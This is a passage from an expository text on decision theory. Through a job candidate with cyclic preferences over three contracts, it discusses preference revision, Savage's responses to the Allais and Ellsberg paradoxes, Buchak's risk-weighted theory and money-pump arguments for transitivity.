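| B ≻ A ≻ C | A ≻ B and C ≻ A | 2 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | A ≻ B and B ≻ C | 2 |

A natural rule is to change as little as possible. This rule eliminates the last three rankings but leaves the first three tied, because each reverses only one preference.

A more sophisticated way of counting won't help her choose a ranking. If we relabel the contracts so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, her cycle stays the same, but the first ranking in the table becomes the second, the second becomes the third, and the third becomes the first. A rule that considers only the pattern of her preferences therefore cannot favour any of these three rankings over the others. To choose, she needs other information, about the contracts or about how she came to prefer one to another.

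Savage faced a two-way tie, since reversing either of his preferences would have satisfied P2.

### Weakening a preference

As we saw earlier, the candidate still violates transitivity if she weakens C ≻ A instead of reversing a preference, whether she becomes indifferent between A and C or stops comparing them.

In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a weaker condition that separates these two cases. Preferences are *Suzumura-consistent* if no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one leads from an option back to itself. The indifferent candidate fails, since A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ~ A make such a chain. The candidate with a gap passes, because no weak preference leads from C back to A. For an agent who has ranked every pair, Suzumura's condition is equivalent to transitivity, so it permits more than transitivity does only when some pairs are unranked.

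The leniency is reasonable because an agent who meets the condition can fill the gaps in her preferences without giving up any preference she already has. *Suzumura‐consistent relations* describes Suzumura's proof that such an agent can extend her preferences to a complete and transitive ranking.

The candidate who drops C ≻ A can fill the resulting gap in only one way, because the only complete and transitive ranking that keeps A ≻ B and B ≻ C is A ≻ B ≻ C, the first in the table. Dropping the preference is a smaller change than reversing it, and it gives her time, but the two preferences she keeps already determine the ranking. To stay neutral between the three smallest repairs, she would have to drop all three preferences, leaving her with none among the contracts.

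### Theories of preference revision

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published a formal theory of preference change in 1995. He modelled it on the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson had developed in the 1980s. In AGM, a person accepts a new belief and gives up just enough of her old ones to stay consistent. Hansson's agent does the same with preferences. She may also lose a preference without gaining one, and options may enter or leave the set she is considering.

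Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, apply this approach to a case very like the candidate's. An agent ranks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, and then comes to prefer 3 to 1. She has to accept the new preference, so she must give up at least one of the old ones. Haret and Wallner decide which by ranking the comparisons themselves. If the comparison of 1 with 2 matters more to her, she ends up with 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2. If the comparison of 2 with 3 matters more, she ends up with 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1. If they matter equally, she gives up both and keeps only 3 ≻ 1.

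With more options, she keeps every comparison that isn't in dispute, then tries to restore the others in order of importance. Suppose she starts with 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 and again learns that she prefers 3 to 1. She keeps 1, 2 and 3 above 4. If 1 ≻ 2 is more important than 2 ≻ 3, she restores it first. Restoring 2 ≻ 3 as well would create a cycle, so she leaves it out and has 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4.

Haret and Wallner prove that any revision method that satisfies a few plausible conditions works as if it followed a ranking of comparisons. They aim to ensure that whatever the agent gives up, she does so coherently, and they don't claim to know which ranking is right.

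Haret and Wallner's *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* shows how hard it is to do without such a ranking. In their example, a streaming service believes a user likes arthouse films best, then biopics, then comedies, but the user reports preferring comedies to arthouse films. The service could adopt the new ranking that reverses the fewest pairs in the old one, but moving comedies to the top and moving arthouse films to the bottom tie at two reversals each. Haret and Wallner show that the tie remains under any measure of distance between rankings that meets a few mild conditions, one of which is that the options' names make no difference. They suggest breaking the tie by intensity, so that the service keeps whichever comparison the user would be more reluctant to give up.

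Other theorists break such ties by convention. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, describe Alice, who ranks apples over pears, pears over oranges and oranges over bananas. She then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. She has to give up her preference for apples over bananas and at least two others, because her remaining preferences would otherwise imply it. She could stop preferring pears and oranges to bananas, stop preferring apples to pears and oranges, or give up both apples over pears and oranges over bananas. Their algorithm always chooses the first option, which moves bananas to the top. It is fast, and no other option is a smaller change, but Alice's tastes give no reason to choose that option over the others.

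Alechina and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard when an agent has to remove several preferences together. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this quickly in every case, so an agent with many conflicting preferences may be unable to work out which change is smallest.

An agent can also limit a less important preference without deleting it. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who prefers smoking to not smoking, and a peaceful, healthy life to one in which friends nag. The smoker believes that smoking and a peaceful life don't go together, and decides that peace is more important. The preference for peace stays the same, but the preference for smoking becomes conditional. The smoker now prefers not to smoke if life is peaceful, but still prefers to smoke if it isn't. The candidate could do something similar by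 preferring C to A only if she turns out to need the money.

These theories fit the candidate imperfectly, because they give one preference priority over the rest. Haret and Wallner's agent must accept the new preference, whereas the candidate found her three preferences together, and forming C ≻ A last is no reason to trust it most. The main rival to Hansson's model is a Bayesian one by Richard Bradley. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's model disregards relevant information the agent already has, particularly about which options are similar and where her preferences are incomplete. The same objection applies to any theory that uses only the agent's rankings.

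### What could break the tie?

The candidate could keep the preferences she is most confident of, though low confidence is a poor sign of a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which more than 4,000 people made over 74,000 decisions. People often reported low confidence in a choice without thinking they could have chosen better. They were unsure whether a gamble would pay off, nearly indifferent, or unclear about what ought to matter.

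The experiments included the common ratio effect, the violation of independence in Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions about $10 and $13.50. If low confidence indicates error, the people who did *not* violate independence were the ones in error. Bernheim and colleagues also looked for the same pattern of choices in similar tasks that involve no risk and have an objectively best answer. By this second method, the violators were in error. But the pattern mostly disappeared once people understood that these tasks involved no risk, so this isn't good evidence against the violators either.

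Low confidence may still help the candidate decide which preference to change. If she is unsure about B ≻ C because she is nearly indifferent between B and C, she loses little by reversing it, whether or not it was a mistake. Savage did not say which of his two preferences he was surer of, but he reported that the one he gave up still attracted him, so he probably wasn't just dropping the weaker one.

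When Savage trusted the ticket table over Allais's percentages, he was relying on the frame, the way the choice was presented when each preference was formed. But someone who values certainty, as Allais did, will trust the table less. We can't use the frame to decide which preference to keep unless we already know what a good frame should emphasize.

The remaining way to choose which preference to change is to look at the reasons behind each one. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, suggest that when a reason stops motivating us, the preferences that depend on it should change and others should not. Someone who no longer cares that philosophy is an intellectual pursuit might come to prefer carpentry as a career, but probably not mathematical logic, which is also an intellectual pursuit.

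The candidate's reasons are more informative than her cycle. She thinks $500 is a small price for each step up in rank, but $1,000 is too much for both, even though she would be paying the same total for the same two steps. If each step is worth more than $500 to her, she should have A ≻ B ≻ C. If each is worth less, she should have C ≻ B ≻ A. The second ranking reverses two of her preferences, so the rule of changing as little as possible would have excluded it. Two of the three rankings that reverse only one preference look odd, because they require one promotion to be worth $500 to her and the other not. One of them could be right if, say, the step from assistant to associate professor brought tenure.

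Reasons also explain Savage's reversal better than confidence or the frame does. He had taken one ticket in a hundred seriously in the first situation and ignored it in the second, and he found no reason he endorsed for treating it differently. He then used his taste for the gift to decide which preference to change. Allais thought that certainty justified the different treatment. Looking at reasons therefore narrows the disagreement to whether certainty is worth anything in itself, but doesn't resolve it.

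### Is there a true preference underneath?

The economists who treat violations as mistakes hiding a person's true preferences would see the candidate as trying to discover what she really preferred all along.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this idea treats a human being as a faultless rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer chooses whichever of cake or fruit is displayed most prominently. To show that one of these choices is an error, we would have to show that he would choose differently with full information, unlimited attention, perfect self-control and faultless reasoning. But a person with all of these might still want cake more when it is in front of him, because faultless reasoning starts from his desires, which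 may still depend on the display.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If someone orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, we can disregard that order as evidence of what she wants, whatever we think about the rest of her preferences. Bernheim and colleagues similarly set aside choices that fail a test for error, without assuming that the remaining choices are free of error. They assume that people have objectives, but those objectives needn't obey independence.

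Hausman's reply works for mistakes about facts. It is less help to Savage or the candidate, who knew the prizes and the salaries and still had conflicting preferences. In such cases Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden seem to be right that there need not be a consistent underlying ranking. If the candidate decides that a promotion is worth more to her than $500, she may be settling the question for the first time. She can settle it well or badly, depending on how carefully she thinks about the jobs.

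### Describing the outcomes more finely

She might instead deny that anything needs repair. Maurice, the reluctant mountaineer, could do this by distinguishing two ways of staying at home, and we can treat Allais's gambles similarly. A person who draws ticket 1 gets nothing in either Gamble 2 or Gamble 4, but in Gamble 2 she also has to live with having turned down a certain fortune, while in Gamble 4 she would probably have got nothing anyway. If regret is part of the outcome, then "nothing" is worse in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4.

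This removes the contradiction. As before, let *m* and *b* be the utilities of $500,000 and $2,500,000, and let plain "nothing" have a utility of 0. Let *d* be the amount by which regret makes it worse. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 now requires

0.11*m* > 0.10*b* − 0.01*d*,

and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 still requires

0.10*b* > 0.11*m*.

Both hold whenever 10*b* − 11*m* is greater than 0 and less than *d*. For instance, if *m* is 100 and *b* is 111, both hold for any *d* above 10. P2 no longer connects the two choices either, because it applies only if Gambles 2 and 4 have the same consequence on ticket 1.

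As Maurice's case showed, such distinctions need a limit. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Regret is such a difference, because it is unpleasant and it is rational to prefer an outcome without it. The candidate can't count holding Contract C after refusing A and holding it after refusing B as different outcomes unless she can say what is better about one of them.

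Under Broome's limit, we have to judge which preferences between outcomes are rational before we can apply the axioms, and that requires some view about what is worth caring about. A defender of the theory may find this acceptable, but it undermines the idea that decision theory leaves tastes entirely to the agent.

Passing Broome's test shows only that regret *could* justify the preferences. It justifies a particular person's preferences only if regret is her actual reason for them. To find out, we could ask her to suppose that she will never learn which ticket came up, or that a pill will prevent any regret. If she would still choose Gambles 1 and 4, her reason must be something else and the violation remains.

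### Ellsberg's urns

Some people who violate the axiom willingly admit it. In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described two problems in which people do this. The simpler one uses an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and you choose one bet from each pair.

| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
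| Bet I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer I to II and IV to III. The two pairs differ only in the yellow column, where the bets within each pair pay the same, so these preferences violate P2. No single assignment of probabilities fits them either. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, while preferring IV to III implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and hence that black is more likely than red.

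Taking regret into account does not justify these preferences. In each pair, choosing the wrong bet costs you $100 if the ball is red or black and nothing if it is yellow, so someone who wanted to minimise regret would treat the pairs alike.

In the other problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. Many still prefer to bet on red from the first urn when it holds only 49 red balls.

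In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg describes putting such problems to colleagues and giving them time to reconsider. The economist Paul Samuelson was among those who obeyed the axioms, or said they would. The statistician Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others violated them cheerfully, or decided with regret "to satisfy their preferences and let the axioms satisfy themselves". Several had believed in the axioms until then. These conversations show that a well-informed person can persist in violating the axioms, but they were informal and involved only a few experts, so they are weak evidence of how common this is.

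In defence of these people, Ellsberg argued that they were following a different rule. Besides asking how desirable the prizes are and how likely the events are, they ask how much they know about the likelihoods. When they know little, they give extra weight to the worst case that seems reasonable. Ellsberg's formula for the value of a bet is

*ρ* × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − *ρ*) × (lowest reasonable expected utility),

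where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. Give $100 a utility of 6 and $0 a utility of 0, and suppose that she guesses there are 30 balls of each colour but has a confidence of only 1/4.

| | Best estimate | Worst case | Value when *ρ* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bet II | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bet III | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Bet IV | 4 | 4 | 4 |

She prefers Bet I to Bet II and Bet IV to Bet III, as most people do. If a sample from the urn raised her confidence to 3/4, the value of Bet II would rise to 1.5 and that of Bet III to 3.5. With complete confidence, she would maximise expected utility.

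Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that someone who breaks Savage's axioms counts the bad possibilities twice, since her best estimate already takes them into account. She replies that she would bet pennies on her estimate, but knows how little information it is based on. Ellsberg pointed out that her preferences are transitive and that she never picks a bet that is worse than another whatever happens. He saw no obvious reason to think she would do better in the long run by obeying Savage. He did not claim to have proved her rational, and admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts about her reasoning. But he thought it would be rash to call her irrational just for breaking an axiom, and added that he had such preferences himself.

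### Savage's letters

Ellsberg reported that Savage, when last tested, also wanted to keep the preferences that violated the theory. Savage never discussed this in print. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, went through Savage's papers at Yale to find out how he reacted.

In March 1962 the statistician Bruno de Finetti, Savage's ally and frequent correspondent, asked Savage whether he had read Ellsberg's claim that Savage had been inconsistent. Savage replied that Ellsberg was intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject, and that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. He did not deny the violation. Two months later Savage told the economist William Fellner, who had made a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas were no advance for Savage's own normative purposes.

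When Fellner persisted, Savage became more accommodating. In June 1963 he wrote that his assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though still almost the best he could propose, and in July that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along". Zappia concludes that Savage objected mainly to the lack of an alternative set of axioms. That seems fair, though there is little surviving correspondence with Ellsberg, and Savage's silence about the violation could mean several things.

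Savage seems to have treated two violations of the same axiom differently. He reversed a preference when faced with Allais's gambles, but with Ellsberg's urns he apparently kept both his preferences and the theory, while conceding that the theory might need replacing. Savage had already acknowledged in his book the weakness Ellsberg found, which is that the theory takes no account of our feeling surer of some probabilities than others. In 1989, 18 years after Savage died, David Schmeidler published axioms for a theory that allows for preferences like Ellsberg's. Zappia thinks these axioms are arguably the kind of replacement Savage was asking for.

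### Buchak's rival standard

For Allais's gambles, Lara Buchak defends a well-developed alternative in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In expected utility theory, an agent's beliefs fix the probabilities and her desires fix the utilities, and nothing else about her affects how she ranks gambles. Buchak thinks the agent also has to decide how much the prospect of doing better should count against the risk of doing worse. A function *r* represents this decision by assigning a weight to each probability, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1.

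An agent values a gamble with three outcomes by starting with the utility of the worst. She adds the improvement from the worst to the middle outcome, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting at least the middle one. She then adds the improvement from the middle to the best, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is now the chance of getting the best. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious, because she discounts improvements she isn't certain to get.

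Suppose she is cautious in this way and the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 1 and 2.

- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage first did. With this *r*, any utility between 1.21 and 2.99 for the larger prize gives the same preferences.

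Buchak's theory keeps transitivity and weakens P2. The shared consequences of two acts can be ignored only if changing them leaves the events in the same order from worst to best. In Allais's case the order changes. When tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000, ticket 1 is the unluckiest draw in Gamble 2, but when they pay nothing, all of them are as unlucky as ticket 1. (Whether an agent can follow such a theory through a sequence of choices is a separate difficulty.)

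Adopting this standard would not excuse every violation. The candidate's cycle violates Buchak's theory as well as Savage's. Ellsberg's pattern does too, at least if the agent has a definite probability for each colour, because preferring I to II still implies that the agent thinks red is more likely than black, and preferring IV to III still implies the opposite. An agent who wants to keep both Allais's preferences and Ellsberg's needs yet another theory.

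### Reflection or excuse?

Giving up the standard is sometimes legitimate, since Savage allowed that thorough deliberation could lead someone to modify the principle. But if someone discovers that she has violated an axiom and then says she never much liked it, she deserves suspicion.

A person who moves from expected utility to Buchak's theory because of Allais's gambles acquires a function *r* that also applies to her choices of insurance, pension and surgeon. If she is cautious about the gambles because her *r*(*p*) = *p*², she should be about as cautious in those other choices, and she may dislike some of the results. If she accepts them anyway, that is good evidence that she has changed her mind about risk. She has only redescribed her violation if she wants *r* to apply to one pair of gambles and nothing else.

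Her reason for giving up the standard should also be one that would have counted before her preferences violated it. Ellsberg's violators meet this condition. They say that having little information makes them wary, which implies that they will obey the axioms when betting on coins and dice and come closer to obeying them as they learn more about the urn's contents. Someone could hold that view without ever having violated P2. A person fails the condition if she gives up independence when it would rule out a gamble she likes, then appeals to it the next day to criticise a colleague.

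These tests rule out excuses, but a standard can pass them and still be bad. The candidate could replace transitivity with a rule of her own: take the higher rank unless it costs more than $500, and otherwise take the higher salary. The rule is general, she could have stated it before she met the dean, and it applies to contracts she hasn't seen. It also produces the same cycle she started with. Her preferences satisfy her new standard, but whichever contract she holds, she would give up something to exchange it for another.

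## Do money pumps give the agent a reason to repair?

The rule the candidate devised about rank and salary permits her cyclic preferences, but the dean can make money from them. Suppose she holds Contract A and he charges $1 for each exchange.

| Offer | She gives up | She gets | She accepts because | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C ≻ A | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | B ≻ C | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | A ≻ B | $3 |

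After three trades she has A again and is $3 poorer, although she could have kept A for nothing. The dean can then start over. The scheme works as long as she prefers each new option enough to pay the fee, and if $1 is too much he can charge a cent.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published this example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In their version, a department head collects bribes from a Mr. S. The name "money pump" appeared ten years later.

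The candidate already knew that her preferences violate transitivity. She needs to find out whether losing the $3 gives her a new reason to change them.

### When one of the trades is a tie

In the milder case, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C. If the dean asks for $1 to exchange A for C, she will refuse, because she doesn't prefer C to A. He could instead offer that exchange for free. If she accepts, she will then pay $1 to exchange C for B and another $1 to exchange B for A, and end up with A and $2 less. But she could just as reasonably have kept A at the start.

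Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent, given her preferences, to go along at every step. A pump is *non-forcing* if going along is never irrational but at some step she could also rationally refuse. The free exchange makes this pump non-forcing, which weakens it as an argument because she can reply that she would have kept A.

To get a forcing pump, Gustafsson uses what he calls a souring, a version of an option that is certain to be slightly worse in some way the agent cares about. Suppose the candidate starts with A minus $1. She was indifferent between A and C, so she should now prefer C to A minus $1. If the dean charges 25 cents a trade, she pays to move from A minus $1 to C, then to B, and then back to A minus $1. She strictly prefers to make each trade, and she ends up 75 cents poorer.

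This assumes that losing a dollar breaks the tie. Someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston may remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Insisting that she must now prefer Austin assumes a small part of transitivity, the axiom in dispute. Gustafsson accepts this and offers another argument that uses three lotteries over the contracts.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
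|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

On the first two draws, Lottery 1 gives her a contract she prefers to Lottery 2's, and on the third she likes the two contracts equally. The same is true of Lottery 2 compared with Lottery 3, and of Lottery 3 compared with Lottery 1, except that the tie is on a different draw each time. If she prefers a lottery that is better on some draws and worse on none, as anyone who accepts Savage's sure-thing principle should, her preferences among the lotteries form a strict cycle, and the dean can charge her for every exchange.

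### Seeing the whole series coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person with cyclic preferences can see what is happening and stop trading: "He need not act as if he wore blinders." Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* that people often lose out to someone who knows more than they do, which is no sign of irrationality. So a pump is evidence against the candidate's preferences only if it works when she knows everything the dean plans to do.

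Suppose the dean announces all three offers in advance and says he will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then use backward induction, starting with the last offer.

1. At offer 3 she would hold B and have paid $2. She would pay another $1 for A, because A ≻ B.
2. At offer 2 she would hold C and have paid $1. If she accepted B, she would go on to end up with A, having paid $3. She prefers C for $1, so she would refuse.
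3. At offer 1 she holds A. Accepting leads to C for $1, which she prefers to A, so she accepts.

She makes one trade and stops. She still prefers B to the contract she ends up with, but she knows she wouldn't keep B if she took it. Rabinowicz shows that foresight protects her in any pump of this kind, however many contracts and rounds it has. She correctly predicts where the first trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that result to what she already has.

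### Pumps that foresight does not stop

In 1997 Rabinowicz found that the dean can get around this by being persistent. Suppose he makes an offer on each of three days, and if she refuses one, he repeats it the next day. What she ends up with then depends only on how many trades she makes: with none she keeps A, with one she has C and has paid $1, with two she has B and has paid $2, and with three she has A again and has paid $3.

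On the last day she will accept whatever he offers, since each trade brings her a contract she prefers. She knows this on the second day, so she can see that accepting will lead to one more trade in total than refusing, and one more trade always leaves her with something she likes better. The same reasoning applies on the first day, when accepting means she ends up with A after paying $3, and refusing means she ends up with B after paying $2. She accepts all three offers knowing where they lead, because refusing an offer would only postpone it.

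To reason this way, she has to predict what she would do after an irrational refusal. It isn't clear why she should trust herself to be rational on the second day if she had just been irrational on the first. A pump that Gustafsson published with Rabinowicz in 2020 avoids the difficulty. The candidate again starts with A, and she knows the whole tree:

```
Offer 1 --- accept ---> A, and she is $1 poorer
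   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 2 --- accept ---> B
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 3 --- accept ---> C
   |
 refuse
   |
   +------------------> A, and she has paid nothing
```

Any acceptance ends the series. At offer 3 she would take C, because C ≻ A. So at offer 2 she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At offer 1 she is therefore choosing between A minus $1 and B. If having A rather than B is worth more than a dollar to her, she pays the dollar, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

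This argument doesn't require her to trust herself after a mistake. If she could reach offer 3 without making an irrational choice, she would expect to take C there. That would make it irrational to refuse B at offer 2, so she can't reach offer 3 rationally. Likewise, if she could reach offer 2 without an irrational choice, she would expect to take B there. That would make it irrational to refuse at offer 1, so she can't reach offer 2 rationally either. Her only rational choice is to accept the first offer, and no further choices follow it.

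By adding offers to the start of the decision tree, Gustafsson raises the price of keeping A to over $1,000,000, provided that small changes in money don't break the agent's preference cycle.

A candidate who has dropped C ≻ A, and now has no ranking of A and C, is still at risk of exploitation. Suppose small sums don't help her compare the two. The dean offers her A minus $1, then, if she keeps refusing, A minus $2, then C, and finally a choice between keeping A and taking C minus $1. She could reasonably choose either at the end, so she should take C at the third offer, because refusing it might leave her with C minus $1 and can't get her anything she prefers to C. At the second offer, then, she might take A minus $2 or wait for C. To rule out A minus $2, she pays $1 at the start. This pump of Gustafsson's relies on a principle of caution, that she should avoid an option that might turn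 out worse and can't turn out better. Someone who is certain which unranked option she would choose may doubt that she needs to be so cautious. But if the principle is right, she can't leave A and C unranked permanently without some risk of exploitation.

### Paying not to find out

The candidate violates transitivity. People with Ellsberg's preferences, who would rather bet on an urn whose contents they know, can satisfy transitivity and still violate P2. Ellsberg thought this violation was harmless, since they never choose a bet that is worse whatever happens. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) prove in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that when these people make a sequence of choices, they can end up worse off whatever happens.

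In Ellsberg's two-urn example, one urn holds half red and half black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from each urn. Each of four tickets pays $100 if it wins.

| Balls drawn (known urn, unknown urn) | Known red | Unknown red | Known black | Unknown black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | wins | wins | loses | loses |
| black, black | loses | loses | wins | wins |
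| red, black | wins | loses | loses | wins |
| black, red | loses | wins | wins | loses |

An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on red from an urn whose mix of red and black balls is known than from one whose mix is unknown, and the same holds for black. Before she chooses, she learns that someone will announce whether the balls drawn from the two urns match in color.

1. If the balls match, the two red tickets win or lose together, so she will be indifferent between them. The same goes for the two black tickets.
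2. If the balls differ, unknown red wins exactly when known black does, and known red wins exactly when unknown black does. She must therefore rank unknown red against known red in the same way as known black against unknown black.
3. Suppose that, after hearing that the balls differ, she prefers known black to unknown black. By step 2, she also prefers unknown red to known red. She now prefers known red, but whatever the announcement, she will like unknown red at least as much.
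4. Suppose instead that she doesn't prefer known black to unknown black. Then the same thing happens with the black tickets. She now prefers known black, but whatever the announcement, she will like unknown black at least as much.

Elga and Gustafsson call this a preference reversal. The agent can foresee that, whatever is announced, her strict preference will disappear or reverse.

A seller can use the reversal against her. Suppose it affects the red tickets, and she holds known red with a $1 charge that she must pay whatever happens. After the announcement, the seller will offer to exchange her ticket for unknown red with no charge. She will accept whatever is announced, since she will like unknown red at least as much and will also save $1. But before the announcement, she prefers known red, even with a $2 charge, to unknown red with no charge. (If she doesn't, the seller can use smaller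 charges.) So if he offers then to go away for another $1, she pays him. She has in effect paid to avoid free information, since she could have kept her ticket with its original charge by refusing every offer.

The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The agent's preferences among bets are complete and transitive, and remain so when she learns something.
- Her preferences among outcomes don't change, and she knows all this and the whole series of choices.
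- Once she has learned something, her preferences depend only on what the bets pay in the cases that are still possible.
- She always dislikes an added charge, but a small enough charge doesn't overturn a strict preference.
- She chooses rationally at every point that she can reach without an irrational choice, and takes her predictions of those choices into account.

The list includes neither P2 nor any particular way of representing her uncertainty. Leaving out P2 matters because an argument that assumed it would not persuade anyone who rejects it. The fourth assumption excludes people who care about ambiguity only as a tie-breaker and would not pay a cent to avoid it. Elga and Gustafsson also give a version of the pump for people who don't look ahead. The last assumption is probably the most open to challenge, since an agent who kept to a plan she had made before the announcement would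 escape the pump. The next section covers whether she may do so.

Savage apparently kept both his Ellsberg preferences and P2. He would have learned nothing new from Elga and Gustafsson's proof about whether the two conflict, but it would have given him a reason to side with P2 that didn't depend on his already accepting it. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge, however, that their conclusion is conditional. To infer that ambiguity aversion is irrational, one must also show that suitable preferences without it avoid the money pumps, and answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality.

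### A saving or a symptom?

On a practical reading, the candidate should repair her preferences because it will save her money. This is a reason, but usually a small one. If there is one chance in a thousand that a dean will take $3 from her, repair is worth about a third of a cent, and an hour spent thinking about the contracts is worth more to her than that. She would lose this reason if the dean retired, and she would have a reason not to repair her preferences if somebody paid her to keep them. The reason also does not depend on her having accepted transitivity. Gustafsson does not rely on it, or claim that pumps are common or that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects.

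The alternative is to treat the pump as an illustration of a fault that already existed. Adrian Piper (2014) reads the original example this way in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had already said that Mr. S's preferences were inconsistent, and they brought in the department head to make the point obvious. Mr. S would have been just as irrational if he had never paid a bribe.

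If so, the series of trades may be unnecessary. In an earlier paper, Gustafsson suggested that the dean could offer the candidate all three contracts at once, since whichever one she took, she would prefer another. Piper objects that a single choice reveals only one favourite, so only several choices can reveal a cycle. That is right if preferences are whatever choices reveal. But if preferences are judgements, the candidate can hold all three preferences before she chooses anything.

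On this reading, the pump gives her no reason to repair her preferences beyond any she already had, because she knew they were inconsistent before the dean arrived.

The argument in Gustafsson's book fits neither reading. He argues that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, and that there is a possible situation in which cyclic preferences force the candidate to do this. He adds that whether she is rational shouldn't depend on which situation she happens to be in. On this argument, her preferences are irrational even if she never meets a dean, and the pump is evidence for transitivity. That makes it most useful to someone who is thinking of giving transitivity up. Of the candidate's four ways out of the conflict, giving up the standard is the only one that still lets the dean take her money.

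Rabinowicz accepts that foresighted agents can be exploited but denies that this proves them irrational. An attitude can be well grounded and still have bad consequences, as in the following example. An agent thinks there is a 1/5 chance that someone will brainwash her tonight, so that tomorrow she gives some claim a probability of only 1/2. She thinks that if this happens, the claim's real probability will be 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair:

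- for 1, a bet that pays 5 if her probability falls to 1/2;
- for 15, a bet that pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her probability does not fall.

If it falls, he buys the second bet back for 10, a price that now seems fair to her. She gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. If it doesn't fall, she loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. She loses 1 either way, even though her distrust of her future opinion was sensible.

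He also compares an agent at different times to a married couple with shared money. If the wife prefers B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B, a trader can move them from A to B to C and back to A by dealing with each in turn, though neither has cyclic preferences.

Both comparisons have a weakness, which Rabinowicz partly concedes. The brainwashed agent and the couple lose money because their opinions or preferences differ from one trade to the next, whereas the candidate has the same preferences at every offer and knows that she will. As Gustafsson points out in reply to a similar defence, we would expect such an agent to be able to coordinate with herself. If she can't, the fault can only lie in the structure of her preferences.

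But this doesn't refute the more general point about grounds. The dean's profit shows that holding all three preferences together costs her money, but not that her reasons for any of them are bad. She can find out whether they are bad only by examining them.

### Can she refuse to trade instead?

Refusing to pay for exchanges protects the candidate from the dean's original scheme, and it is easier than revising a preference. But a candidate who never pays for an exchange will also turn down a single, final trade that she wants.

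It works less well against the tree. If she refuses only the first offer, she goes on to take B, which she likes less than A minus $1. To keep A without paying, she must also refuse B, knowing that she will refuse C as well. She could do this by sticking to a plan, but when the last offer came she would have to refuse C even though she prefers it to A.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a subtler policy called self-regulation. The candidate avoids, if she can, any option that might lead to a result she would not have picked from the full list of possible results. She refuses the first offer because it might lead to A minus $1, which nobody would pick if they could have A. Gustafsson argues that the backward-induction argument still applies to her and describes a pump in which the policy does not help her.

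In a simplified version, the candidate holds a ticket that gives her an equal chance of contracts A, B and C. The dean offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer her, for $2, the contract she prefers to the one she has drawn: C if she drew A, A if she drew B, and B if she drew C. She knows she will accept, so refusing now would leave her with the same equal chance of each contract but $2 poorer. She therefore pays the $1. Self-regulation can't rule this out, because she would not have picked either result from the full list, which includes keeping her ticket and paying nothing.

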